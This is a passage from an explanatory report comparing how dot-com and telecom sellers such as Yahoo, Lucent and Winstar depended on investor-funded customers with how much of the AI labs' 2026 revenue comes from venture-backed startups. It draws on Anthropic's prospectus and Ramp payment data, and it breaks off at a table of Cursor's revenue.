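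A seller can fail without losing much revenue if it has borrowed on the expectation of growth funded by its customers' investors. A fall in that funding only had to stop Exodus's growth to make the company fail.

Sun Microsystems sold servers and advertised itself as "the dot in dot-com". Startups were only one group of its customers, which also included banks, governments and telephone companies. Its quarterly revenue peaked at about $5.1 billion at the end of 2000, when Yahoo's also peaked, and fell to about $2.9 billion by the third quarter of 2001. Annual revenue fell from $18.3 billion in the year to June 2001 to $12.5 billion the following year.

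Servers last for years, which made Sun's position worse. When a startup closed, its creditors could auction off its nearly new servers, which then competed with Sun's own products. An advertising seller lost one customer, but Sun could also lose a sale to whoever bought the used server.

### Homestore's round trips

Startups' money could become Yahoo's revenue without any deception. A pet-supply startup wanted customers, bought ads that it could have bought elsewhere, and paid in cash. By contrast, in September 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged three former executives of Homestore, which ran property-listing websites including Realtor.com, with fraudulently inflating the company's advertising revenue.

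In the deals, Homestore paid suppliers for products or services it didn't need, on the understanding that they would spend the money on advertising through a large media company. The media company then bought advertising from Homestore. Suppose Homestore pays a supplier $10 million, the supplier spends $9 million of it through the media company, and the media company spends $8 million with Homestore. Homestore reports $8 million of advertising revenue but is $2 million poorer. If it can record the $10 million as an investment, or spread the cost over several years, it also reports a profit.

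The three executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and Homestore restated its accounts. The commission took no action against the company itself because it had cooperated.

The two cases differ in where the money started and whether the seller could keep it. Homestore's revenue began as its own cash, and the purchases depended on one another. Yahoo's revenue came from outside investors, whose money customers chose to spend at Yahoo, so Yahoo kept the cash whatever happened to the customer later. Telecom equipment makers fell in between. They lent customers the money for purchases, but they did so openly, under loan agreements, and the customers wanted the equipment.

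In 2000, Yahoo got 7% of its revenue, or about $78 million, from barter, in which it swapped advertising space for other companies' goods or services instead of cash. Accounting rules let it count these swaps as revenue if it had recently sold similar ads for cash, so the prices that startups paid for ads during the boom also helped to set the value of the swaps.

### Which sellers recovered

Yahoo's revenue reached $953 million in 2002 and $1,625 million in 2003. Yahoo reported revenue of $357 million for the third quarter of 2003, above its quarterly peak in late 2000. The wider US internet advertising market took longer to recover. It shrank from about $8 billion in 2000 to $6 billion in 2002, and passed its 2000 level in 2004.

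The new money came largely from different customers and a different product. Yahoo began charging for services such as personal ads and extra email storage, and its income from fees and listings grew by 20% in 2001 while advertising revenue collapsed. Late in 2001 it also began showing search ads from Overture. Businesses bid against one another for these ads and paid by the click. Advertisers could compare the price of a click with the sales it brought in, so they had a reason to keep buying that didn't depend on a funding round. Overture's revenue rose from $103 million in 2000 to $668 million in 2002, during the worst years of the slump. Yahoo bought the company in 2003.

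Exodus never recovered as an independent business, and the British telecom company Cable & Wireless bought most of it. By early 2002, Yahoo's annual report named its hosting supplier as "Exodus, a Cable & Wireless Service". The data centres kept serving customers who could pay, but Exodus's shareholders got nothing from that. Sun stayed independent until Oracle bought it in 2010, but its highest annual revenue after the crash was about $14 billion, well below its $18.3 billion peak.

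An observer in 2000 could not have used the share of sales to dot-coms to predict which of these companies would recover. That share was about 40% at both Yahoo and Exodus, and Sun had a broad range of established customers. Yahoo and Exodus differed more in their finances. Yahoo ended 2000 with $1.66 billion in cash and securities and no large debts, and the direct cost of running its sites was only 13% of revenue. It could lose $93 million in 2001 and carry on, whereas Exodus owed interest on buildings that were half empty.

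Sun also had plenty of cash, so cash can't be the whole explanation. Its self-funded customers still needed servers after the crash, but they could increasingly do the same work on cheaper machines with Intel processors and the free Linux operating system. Yahoo's site was free, so its readers had no such reason to leave, and as long as they stayed, Yahoo had an audience to sell once it found advertisers who would pay.

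Yahoo's managers had little idea beforehand what that would be. In 1998 Graham showed co-founder Jerry Yang a way to rank shopping results by how much money each link would earn, but Yang wasn't interested. When Graham later urged the other founder, David Filo, to buy Google, Filo replied that search was only 6% of Yahoo's traffic. Graham argues that nobody took search seriously because customers were "writing big checks for banner ads".

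## How did telecom equipment makers finance their own customers?

Yahoo's startup customers paid it with money from outside investors. In the same years, makers of telephone and internet network equipment often lent customers the money to buy their products. Lucent, AT&T's former equipment division, lent the most. Nortel of Canada and Cisco, which made internet routers, also lent heavily.

The riskiest borrowers were new carriers. A 1996 law had opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, and a new carrier had to build its network before it had customers to pay for it. Jato Communications, a Denver startup, got a $50 million credit line from Lucent in early 1999 to buy nearly all of its network equipment, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* (2001). Lending was a condition of winning, or even bidding for, some contracts, according to Lucent's *Annual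 Report 2002* (2002).

### A sale on credit

Suppose a new carrier wants $100 million of switches and has no cash. Lucent lends it the money, and the carrier uses the loan to buy the switches, which cost Lucent $60 million to make. When Lucent delivers them, it reports $100 million of revenue and $40 million of gross profit, and records the loan as an asset. But Lucent has $60 million less cash than before, because it paid to make the switches and the $100 million it received was money it had lent.

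If the carrier repays the loan from its customers' phone bills, Lucent has made an ordinary sale with a long wait for payment. If the carrier repays by borrowing from a bank, Lucent gets its cash and the bank takes over the risk. If the carrier fails, Lucent writes off $100 million. Over the whole period Lucent has lost the $60 million the switches cost, but its accounts show a good year followed by a bad one, and the revenue remains recorded in the good year.

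Lucent could book the revenue only if it reasonably expected payment. One of its tests was whether it could sell the customer's debt to somebody else, which was easiest when lenders were least careful.

### How large the loans were

Lucent's annual report gives these figures, in billions of dollars, for financial years that end in September.

| Year | Loans and guarantees promised | Amount customers had drawn | Set aside for losses | Revenue |
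| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 8.1 | – | – | 28.9 |
| 2001 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 21.3 |
| 2002 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 12.3 |

The $8.1 billion equals 28% of revenue in 2000, but it was a limit on lending over several years. The $3.0 billion that customers had drawn by September 2001 equals 14% of that year's revenue, or 4% of revenue for the three years to that date. Neither ratio is the share of sales that Lucent financed, because the total excludes loans that customers had already repaid, and customers spent some of the money on other makers' equipment.

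According to Tunguz (2025), a venture investor who compares Lucent with Nvidia, Nortel promised $3.1 billion in customer financing, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding, and Cisco promised $2.4 billion. These commitments equalled about 10% of Nortel's sales in 2000, which were roughly $30 billion, and about 13% of Cisco's, which were roughly $19 billion.

Tunguz also reports that Lucent's revenue fell 69%, from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. The first figure seems to include divisions that Lucent later spun off, and the second is its 2002 loss, not its revenue. Without those divisions, revenue was $27.0 billion in 1999 and fell 57% from its peak in 2000.

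### Winstar

In October 1998 Lucent gave a $2 billion credit line to Winstar Communications, which sold phone and internet service to businesses. Winstar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge, according to *In Re: Winstar Comm* (2009), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. In *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc.* (2005), the bankruptcy court found that Lucent expected Winstar to repay the loans by borrowing elsewhere or selling shares.

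At first Lucent was repaid. In May 2000 a group of banks lent Winstar $1.15 billion, which Winstar used, with other funds, to pay off the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. But Winstar had made an operating loss every year since at least 1995, so other lenders and investors had in effect paid for the equipment. In the same month Lucent opened a second $2 billion credit line for Winstar, which had drawn $248.1 million of it by the end of June, according to Winstar's *Final Prospectus* (2000).

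Some of Lucent's loans to Winstar paid for work by a Winstar subsidiary, which built much of the network as Lucent's subcontractor. The subsidiary billed Lucent, Lucent billed Winstar the same amount, and Winstar borrowed that amount from Lucent. About $325 million passed through this arrangement between January 1999 and October 2000. Lucent could not count it as revenue because it didn't control the work. Winstar wanted the arrangement so that it could record the cost as a long-term investment instead of an immediate expense.

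Most telecom borrowers wanted the equipment they bought, but by 2000 Winstar was also buying to help Lucent meet its revenue targets. Its purchases of Lucent equipment were on average eight times as large in the last month of a quarter as in other months. The bankruptcy court found that Winstar didn't need many of these goods and that some never left Lucent's warehouse.

In September 2000 Lucent proposed to sell Winstar $25 million of software. Within nine days the deal had grown to $135 million, although less than $20 million of the software had any value to Winstar. Winstar's executives protested that they had no money, so Lucent promised credits that Winstar would receive before its own payments fell due. The two companies postdated the contracts for these credits, which let Lucent book nearly the whole sale in the financial year then ending.

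Lucent conceded that this was improper and reported it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2004 the SEC charged Lucent with fraudulently or improperly recognising $1.148 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, and Lucent agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. The SEC classed $511 million of this as revenue booked too early and $637 million as revenue that Lucent should never have booked. The total was about 4% of the year's revenue, and Lucent had corrected more than half of it before filing its annual report.

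Lucent was meanwhile trying to get back the money it had lent Winstar. In mid-September 2000, its executives took Bank of New York executives to lunch but failed to sell the bank Winstar's debt. When Siemens, a competitor, lent Winstar $200 million that winter, Lucent threatened to stop lending unless it got the proceeds, and Winstar handed over $188.2 million. In March 2001, Lucent refused to pay about $62 million for the subsidiary's latest work. Winstar missed about $75 million of interest payments and filed for bankruptcy on 18 April. By then Lucent had lent it about $700 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy, Blames Lucent* (2001).

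The Winstar loans accounted for 15 cents of Lucent's loss of $1.08 a share that quarter, according to an Associated Press report carried by News On 6 (2001). That was about $500 million of a total loss of $3.69 billion. Lucent claimed nearly $1 billion from the bankrupt company, but agreed with the trustee that its secured claims were worth about $21 million. The Third Circuit also upheld the order for Lucent to return the $188.2 million. It held that Lucent was an "insider" because the two companies no longer dealt at arm's length.

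### What outsiders could read

Winstar disclosed its dependence on outside funding in its annual report for 1999, filed in March 2000. It had revenue of $445.6 million and an operating loss of $452.5 million that year. It had borrowed $835.8 million from Lucent and could borrow another $1,164.2 million. It held $246 million in cash and short-term investments and warned that it might be unable to fund its operations without new capital.

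Winstar's growth was also weaker than it looked. Revenue rose by $201 million in 1999, but $104 million of the increase came from "enhanced network products", which were mostly one-time sales of network capacity and equipment. Winstar named Lucent and Williams Communications among its large customers, and it owed Williams $337.7 million under long-term leases. Such two-way dealings can be innocent, but they make it harder to tell how much outside demand a company has.

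Lucent's investors saw much less. The *Lucent Technologies Research Report* quotes the company's annual report for 2000, which gave its promises of credit as a single total of about $6.7 billion. (The later figure of $8.1 billion includes guarantees, which probably explains the difference.) According to Compound Semiconductor's *Lucent Technologies Reports Results for Fourth Fiscal Quarter*, Lucent attributed its growth in the last quarter of that year to "strong sales to competitive and incumbent local exchange carriers". The "competitive" carriers were new companies such as Winstar, and the "incumbent" ones were the established phone companies. To judge whether the new carriers could pay, investors had to find out who they were and read their accounts.

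A few people doubted that Winstar could survive. The finance professor Cecelia Ricci told eWeek (*Vendor Financing Backfires*, 2001) that she had looked at the company's balance sheet the year before and concluded in about three hours that it had "absolutely no chance of survival". She said this after the bankruptcy, so hindsight may have made her remember being more certain than she was. Asensio, a short seller that stood to gain if Winstar's shares fell, compared Winstar's projected $30 million of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation with more than $540 million a year of interest and preferred dividends. Most investors either missed this or expected new funding to arrive in time. In March 2000 the shares held by outside investors were worth $4.4 billion.

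### Capacity swaps

Carriers could also create revenue without a loan by selling one another "indefeasible rights of use", which are irrevocable rights to use a fibre strand, or part of its capacity, for a set number of years.

If two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years, each records $100 million of revenue immediately. Each treats the capacity it bought as an asset and spreads the cost over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Leaving aside the cost of the capacity they sold, both report $95 million of extra profit in the first year, although the two payments cancel out.

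A swap makes sense if each carrier has spare fibre where the other needs it. It is harder to detect than a bad loan because it leaves no debt to default on. But a carrier that relies on swaps for growth needs bigger swaps each year.

The SEC alleged that by mid-1999, managers at Qwest, a long-distance carrier, could see that sales of telecom services would miss their forecasts, so they began selling capacity that Qwest had previously described as its "principal asset". When demand for that fell too, Qwest bought capacity from other companies that agreed to buy from Qwest in return. In its charges against Qwest executives, the SEC said Qwest should not have recognised any revenue upfront on these sales. It alleged that some executives had backdated contracts and some had secretly given buyers letters allowing them to exchange their capacity later, a right that would have ruled out recognising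 the revenue upfront.

Tech Monitor reported that Qwest also sold $450 million of equipment to KMC Telecom and then bought internet services from KMC. According to InternetNews' *SEC Opens Informal Inquiry into Qwest*, the SEC's inquiry covered both this deal and Qwest's sales to customers it had invested in.

Global Crossing, which owned undersea and long-distance cables, was one of Qwest's partners. The two exchanged leases and recorded what came in as cash revenue and what went out as capital spending, according to Light Reading's *Qwest Called on Global Crossing*. Channel Futures' *Tricks of the Trade* reported that Roy Olofson, a former finance executive at Global Crossing, complained that the company had booked $150 million of "cash revenue" from a deal with 360networks without receiving any cash.

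The SEC treated the two companies differently. Qwest settled fraud charges for $250 million, according to Accounting Today's *Qwest Settles SEC Fraud Charges for $250M*. The SEC found that Global Crossing had broken reporting rules and ordered it not to do so again, but imposed no fine and made no finding of fraud, according to Converge Digest (2005). So swapping capacity was not in itself fraud, even when it inflated the revenue of both sides.

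### What the loans caused, and what would have happened anyway

Bad loans to customers were a small part of Lucent's collapse. The company recorded about $2.6 billion in charges for customer financing in 2001 and 2002, roughly a tenth of its $26 billion of losses from continuing operations in those years. Totals of $3.5 billion also include ordinary unpaid bills. Most of the remaining losses came from restructuring, unsold inventory, tax write-offs and sales that fell faster than costs.

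The loans explain more of the fall in revenue, but still a minority. Lucent's revenue dropped by $16.6 billion between 2000 and 2002. Even if customers had spent all $3.0 billion of the outstanding loans at Lucent in 2000 and nothing afterwards, that would explain less than a fifth of the drop. Adding the $1.2 billion that Winstar had repaid brings the share to a quarter, and other repaid customer loans would raise it further. Lucent's five largest customers for wired networks, mostly established phone companies, cut their orders by about $5 billion over the two years. Lucent says customers' weak credit also reduced its sales of wired equipment, but to a lesser degree.

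Overbuilding would have hurt the equipment makers even if they had lent nothing, because carriers stopped ordering equipment when they had more capacity than they could sell. Tunguz cites an estimate that new local carriers, many with identical business plans, overbuilt by $60 billion between 1996 and 2001, and counts 47 that went bankrupt by 2003. Lucent's loans could have paid for only a small part of that overbuilding. Even Winstar had raised almost $1 billion from shareholders and $1.6 billion from public debt by May 2000, so Lucent's $1.2 billion was about a third of its outside funding.

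Still, the effects are hard to separate. Jato would probably never have started without Lucent, according to eWeek, and each carrier that a supplier helped start added to the glut. Lending less also reduced Lucent's sales before the big defaults. In the last quarter of 2000, its revenue was 26% lower than a year earlier, and its finance chief, Deborah Hopkins, listed "a more selective vendor financing" programme among the reasons, InternetNews reported.

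### Warning signs

| Sign | What happened | Could outsiders see it in 2000? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receivables grow faster than sales | Lucent's average wait for payment rose from 95 to 114 days in the 2000 financial year, while revenue grew 7% | Yes |
| Profit comes without cash | Lucent earned $1.4 billion from continuing operations that year, but its operations used up $0.7 billion of cash | Yes |
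| Promises of credit are large compared with sales | Lucent had promised $8.1 billion | Only as a total, without the borrowers' finances |
| A customer repays one loan with another | Winstar repaid Lucent with the banks' money | Yes, in Winstar's prospectus |
| Sales bunch at the end of the quarter | Winstar bought eight times as much as in other months | No |
| The seller can't sell its customers' debt | The Bank of New York didn't buy Winstar's loan | No |

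These figures leave out divisions that Lucent spun off later, so investors in 2000 saw somewhat different numbers. Cash can also run short for reasons other than customers failing to pay. Lucent put $2.2 billion into inventory and unfinished work that year because it was raising production to meet current and expected orders and starting several long projects.

Lucent's receivables were most useful as a warning sign before the crash. In the 2001 financial year, its average wait for payment shortened from 114 days to 80, even as revenue fell by 26% and large borrowers went bankrupt. The measure improved because Lucent was collecting old bills and making fewer new sales.

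A seller can also make its customer loans look smaller by selling them to a separate entity. In September 2000 Lucent and a partner set up a trust to buy Lucent's customer loans. Lucent's own insurance company took on the risk of default, and an outside insurer covered only losses above $90 million. Two years later the trust held about $350 million of loans to five customers, all of which had defaulted.

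## How much AI revenue comes from venture-backed companies?

Public figures on AI labs show how much customers pay, but not where the customers get the money. Since October 2026, they have also shown how much Anthropic's largest customers pay. Lucent's investors faced a similar gap, because they could find out how much credit the company had promised its customers but not whether those customers could repay it.

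### How much revenue there is to divide

Exponential View's total of about $110 billion covers the twelve months to June 2026 and every country except China, according to Wallstreetcn. It includes payments from both consumers and businesses. Exponential View removed double counting but not spending funded by investors. If a startup spends $1 million of its seed round on tokens, the total includes that money.

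OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of the revenue of a group of 34 AI startups, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. The Decoder's summary, *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, puts the group's annual revenue at close to $80 billion, up 112% in six months. The 89% is a share of start revenue only, because the group leaves out Google, Microsoft and other established sellers of AI. The revenue counted also includes money that the two labs pass on to Microsoft, Amazon and Google under revenue-sharing deals.

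The other 32 startups had combined revenue of about $9 billion a year. If they had spent all of it on the two labs' models, they would have supplied an eighth of the labs' revenue. Supplying half would have required about $36 billion, four times their own revenue, with investors paying the difference. So the best-known AI startups can't be the labs' main source of income. But thousands of less prominent companies have also raised venture capital, and many of them sell something other than AI.

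Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives a larger total of $177 billion for companies' spending on AI that year, more than four times its figure for the year before. This is close to Exponential View's $175 billion run-rate only by coincidence, because Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, uses a broader definition and excludes consumers.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows about its customers

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add accounts through September. In 2025 two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue, about $550 million, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet that draws on Reuters' reporting. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%, Sacra reports.

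That comes to about $8.3 billion from five customers, an average of $1.7 billion each. Customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter, so the top five supplied 21%. If these are the same five companies that spent the $8.3 billion, their share fell from about 29% in the first half of the year. Their spending rose from an average of about $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half to about $3.6 billion in the third quarter, but other customers' spending grew faster.

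Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue for that period. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of $230 each.

Excluding the five largest, customers in the $100,000 group spent an average of just under $1.5 million. A startup that has just raised $20 million can afford that for a few years, and a large bank can afford it indefinitely. Exponential View, quoted by DeLong, calls AI "a rounding error" in the accounts of even the companies that spend the most on it. The size of a bill is therefore weak evidence of whether the customer is a startup or an established company.

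Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who paid $100 a year ago now pays about $900, even after counting those who left. Total revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier. If Anthropic measured retention over a similar period, customers it already had in 2025 supplied roughly 70% of its 2026 revenue, and new customers supplied the rest.

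Like Ramp's retention figures, this rate shows that customers value the product, but it doesn't show who funds them. It also covers a whole year, including the second quarter of 2026, when revenue grew by 144%. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter.

### Which large customers are known

The prospectus doesn't name the two customers that each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* identifies them as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Shopifreaks' *Top 1% of customers generate 80% of enterprise revenue* (2026) cites the news site VentureBeat for the claim that the two brought in $1.2 billion of the $5 billion Anthropic reached in 2025.

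QbitAI traces the names of Anthropic's two largest customers to an earlier report by The Information. Those customers supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's run-rate revenue when it was about $4 billion, and some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Later accounts repeated the guess as a fact.

It is reasonable to guess that the two customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Cursor said in 2025 that its most expensive subscription relied on multi-year agreements with Anthropic and other labs, and GitHub began offering Claude in Copilot in 2024. If the guess is right, the two customers were equal in size but funded very differently. Cursor's maker raised $2.3 billion from investors in November 2025, while Microsoft could pay for Copilot's tokens out of its profits. Only half of Anthropic's revenue from the two customers would then have depended on venture capital.

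The press can name other large customers with more confidence, but not their share of revenue. Sacra lists the accounting firms Deloitte and PwC. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC uses it internally and in client work. The data company Snowflake has a multi-year, $200 million partnership with Anthropic, though that sum alone would be far too small to put it in the top five. All three are established businesses. But labs have more reason to announce a deal with Deloitte than with an unknown startup, so a list of named customers probably makes the customer base look older and richer than it is.

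### What Ramp can see

The best evidence about the buyers comes from Ramp's records of card and bill payments, which cover more than 70,000 American businesses, according to the news site TechInformed. Ramp defines AI spending as payments for chatbot and coding-agent subscriptions, tokens, and rented AI chips and related infrastructure. Payment records are more reliable than survey answers, but these cover only Ramp's customers, who aren't typical.

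In July 2026, 56% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI. Only 22% of businesses in a US Census Bureau survey reported using AI at all. Businesses can use AI without paying for it, so the survey figure should be the higher one if the two groups were alike. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the kind of company that chooses Ramp. Delimiter, a minor news site, describes Ramp's customers as mainly startups and midsize companies, possibly leaning towards technology and finance. Ramp acknowledges in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the sample it uses to track individual models leans further towards technology than its main sample.

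Ramp's data may miss much of what large companies buy, which is a more serious limitation than the size of its sample. Customers that buy Claude through a cloud marketplace pay Amazon or Google, and the payment alone doesn't show how much of it was for Claude. These marketplaces accounted for 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023. OpenAI has dismissed conclusions from Ramp's data as "extrapolating from a lemonade stand", according to SaaStr, a publication for software companies. That understates the sample, which SaaStr estimates covers transactions worth between 0.5% and 1% of US GDP.

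Ramp also found that venture-backed businesses spent a median of $76 per employee per month on AI, compared with $7 at businesses owned by private equity firms, which usually buy established companies. TechInformed doesn't explain how Ramp decides which businesses count as venture-backed, or whether a business can stop counting as one. A company that raised $3 million ten years ago and has been profitable ever since could still be included. Anthropic would also count as venture-backed, although its operations brought in more cash than they used in 2026.

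The difference between $76 and $7 also reflects company size and staffing as well as funding, because venture-backed companies tend to be small and full of engineers, and both traits go with heavy AI use. On Ramp, businesses with fewer than 25 employees spent $23 per employee, and those with 100 or more spent $3. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). A small software company that had never raised money might spend much like a venture-backed one.

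Spending per employee also doesn't show which group spends more in total. A 20-person startup that spends $76 per employee pays $1,520 a month, while a 2,000-person company that spends $7 per employee pays $14,000.

### The top 1%

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. In a LinkedIn post that PYMNTS quotes, he says no other software category Ramp tracks is as concentrated. The 80% figure is based on payments Ramp can see, not the labs' own accounts.

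The finding is based on a few hundred companies, since 1% of 70,000 businesses is 700 and 1% of those that pay for AI is about 400. The figures for these companies also change after publication. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* raised its July estimate for the top 1% from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000 when more transactions came in.

By October the median company in the top 1% was spending $10,200 per employee per month, while the median company on Ramp spent $16. A 50-person business at the higher rate would pay $6.1 million a year, or $122,400 per employee, about as much as a second salary. Companies that spend this much are probably running models inside products they sell, or leaving agents to write code for hours at a time. Whether they can keep paying depends on their sales and their investors.

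The research firm YipitData estimated that Anthropic's top 1% of customers supplied 46% of the company's revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. 许 reports the estimate without describing the method.

| Source | Share of revenue | Who supplies it | Out of which customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | 80% | Top 1% | US businesses on Ramp |
| YipitData | 46% | Top 1% | Anthropic's customers, on an unknown definition |
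| Prospectus | 74% | 11,900 customers, or 0.03% | All of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers |
| Prospectus | about 25% | Five customers | All of Anthropic's customers |

YipitData's estimate that the top 1% of customers supplied 25% of revenue in August 2025 can't be based on all 40 million customers. The top 1% would then be 400,000 customers, including the 11,900 that supply 74%. YipitData also seems to miss some very large accounts. Two customers supplied 24% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, which would leave almost nothing for the rest of the top 1%.

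Differences in which customers are counted can explain most of the gap between 46% and 80%. Suppose a lab sells tokens to 10,000 companies, and the top 100 supply 46% of its revenue while the top 1,000 supply 75%. The lab then sells one or two subscriptions to each of 90,000 small firms, which adds 5% to its revenue. The top 1% is now 1,000 companies instead of 100, and its share of revenue rises from 46% to 71%, even though the big customers spend the same as before. Ramp's list has many such small buyers, and YipitData's may have fewer.

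The trends differ too. PYMNTS reports that Ramp's 80% has held steady as more businesses start paying, while YipitData's figure nearly doubled and the top five's share of Anthropic's revenue fell during 2026. These could all be true if spending is spreading from a handful of very large accounts to several hundred or several thousand heavy users. Losing any one customer would then hurt a lab less, but the lab would be just as exposed to a fall in venture funding that hits many of them at once.

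### Are 80% of the top 1% venture-backed?

In October 2026 a second 80% figure began to circulate alongside Ramp's. On 23 October, *Bubble update* (Mark, 2026) republished a Reddit post that says the top 1% of customers supply 80% of spending at the labs and that "of that 1%, 80% are VC backed start ups". The post gives the unrounded figure as 80.4% and credits it to Apollo, an investment firm.

Apollo's *Circularity in AI Shows Up in Token Spending Too*, a note in the daily series by its chief economist Torsten Slok, says that "80% of the top 1% of AI spenders are VC-backed", compared with 13% for the median spender. This is the earliest traceable statement of the 80% figure, and it uses data from Ramp. The note adds that the startups buying the most computing are "paying for it with venture capital rather than organic earnings". No known Ramp publication gives the 80% figure. The closest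 is Kharazian's letter of 11 November, which says only that the top 1% is "largely made up of VC-backed companies in tech, finance, and technical services".

The claim comes from a respectable source, and Ramp's own economist broadly agrees with it. If the claim is right, a company in the top 1% is six times as likely to be venture-backed as one in the middle. But Apollo's second sentence goes beyond the figure it cites, because a company that once raised venture capital doesn't necessarily pay its AI bill with that money.

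The 80% is also a share of companies, not of revenue. Suppose eight out of ten companies are venture-backed. If those eight spend $2 million each and the other two spend $12 million each, venture-backed companies supply $16 million of the $40 million total, or 40%. If the eight spend $5 million each and the other two spend $1 million each, the venture-backed share is 95%.

It also matters how Apollo ranked the spenders, which is unclear from its note. Ramp's published benchmarks use spending per employee. On that measure, a three-person startup spending $30,000 a month ranks far above a 10,000-person bank spending $1 million. A top 1% chosen this way would be full of small startups largely because they have so few employees, and it wouldn't be the same 1% that supplies 80% of the labs' business revenue. Kharazian treats the two groups as the same, which suggests a ranking by total spending,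 but he doesn't give his method either.

Multiplying the two 80% figures suggests that venture-backed companies in the top 1% supply 64% of the labs' revenue from businesses. This holds only if both figures describe the same companies, the venture-backed companies spend as much on average as the others in the top 1%, and Ramp's customers resemble the labs' other business customers.

### OpenAI's consumers

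That last limit matters most for OpenAI, which gets a large share of its revenue from consumers' ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic got only 21% of its revenue from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, including those that companies buy for their staff. Suppose venture-backed companies account for half of each lab's sales to businesses. If businesses pay 90% of one lab's revenue and 40% of the other's, venture-backed companies pay 45% of total revenue at the first and 20% at the second.

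OpenAI's exact revenue mix is harder to establish than Anthropic's because OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus and, according to 许, now leans towards waiting until 2027 to go public. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, but most use it for free. Neely (2026), in *Over 90% of AI spend comes from the top 10% of customers*, cites an estimate by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that fewer than 3% of US households pay for any AI subscription.

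OpenAI also hasn't said what any single customer contributes, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI and Anthropic’s top 1% of customers* (2026). It has said that more than 9,000 organisations have each used over 10 billion tokens through its developer service. That threshold is much lower than the one for Anthropic's 11,900 large customers, who each spent at least $100,000 in a year. Ramp's customers paid between $0.68 and $1.15 per million tokens on average at different points in 2026, and at those prices 10 billion tokens cost $6,800 to $11,500.

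A consumer who pays $20 a month from her wages isn't spending venture capital, so a fall in startup funding would affect OpenAI's subscriptions less directly than its sales to companies. OpenAI's investors may still be subsidising the price she pays. OpenAI has also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which startups could buy with venture capital, as they once did on Yahoo.

### From venture-backed to investor-funded

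Neither lab publishes a breakdown of revenue by how its customers are funded, and no outside dataset provides one. Anthropic has sorted its customers by size and estimated that those who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but no comparable estimate exists for customers that depend on investors.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing information matters. If the 64% figure holds for all of a lab's sales to businesses, and businesses provide 60% of the lab's revenue and consumers the rest, then venture-backed companies supply 38% of the total. If investors' money covers a third of those companies' spending, and the same share of each bill, investors fund 13% of the lab's revenue. If it covers 90%, they fund 35%.

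The true share could also be higher than such a calculation suggests, because some customers without venture funding sell mainly to startups. Anthropic could make a much more accurate estimate by checking its 11,900 large customers against a database of funding rounds. It would then know how much revenue came from venture-backed companies, but it would need those companies' accounts to work out how much of that revenue was paid with investors' money.

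## Do the startups that buy AI earn enough to pay for it?

A venture-backed customer's own sales may or may not be enough to cover its AI bill. Finding out requires comparing what an application company earns from each user with what that user costs.

Suppose a company sells a coding tool for $20 a month. A heavy user gets through $35 of tokens and a light user $3, so the company loses $15 on the first and keeps $17 from the second. If h is the share of subscribers who are heavy users, the average subscriber costs, in dollars,

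35h + 3(1 − h) = 3 + 32h

The average cost equals the $20 price when h, the share of heavy users, is 17/32, or 53%. If a quarter of users are heavy users, the average cost is $11 and the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service) is 45%. If two-thirds are, the average cost is $24.33 and the gross margin is −22%.

A startup can earn enough to pay for its tokens and still lose money after paying staff and rent. With 10,000 subscribers, a quarter of them heavy users, the company takes in $200,000 a month and pays $110,000 for tokens, which leaves $90,000. If staff and rent cost $150,000, it loses $60,000 a month, even though its sales are almost twice its AI bill.

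The share of heavy users can also rise while the price stays the same. Light users have less reason to renew, and a feature that lets the model work unattended for an hour can turn a light user into a heavy one. The company can protect itself by limiting what the fee includes. If the $20 fee covered at most $20 of tokens, and users paid for the rest at cost, the company would no longer lose money on heavy users.

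Gross margin also depends on how a company classifies its costs. Some startups record part of their token spending as marketing, and The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* (2026) gives Cursor as an example. Suppose the invented company also has free users who use $40,000 of tokens a month. Its loss is the same however it records those tokens, but its gross margin is 25% if it counts them as a direct cost and 45% if it counts them as marketing.

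### Cursor's sales and costs

Cursor faced the heavy-user problem in 2025. Its $20 plan had included a fixed number of requests a month, but a request to a coding agent could use many times more tokens than a short question of a year or two earlier. In June, Cursor switched the plan to an allowance measured by what the models cost. Users complained about unexpected charges, and the company apologised and offered refunds.

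Cursor's sales kept growing very fast. The table gives its annualised revenue. The first and last figures come from Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, published by Sacra.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Source |
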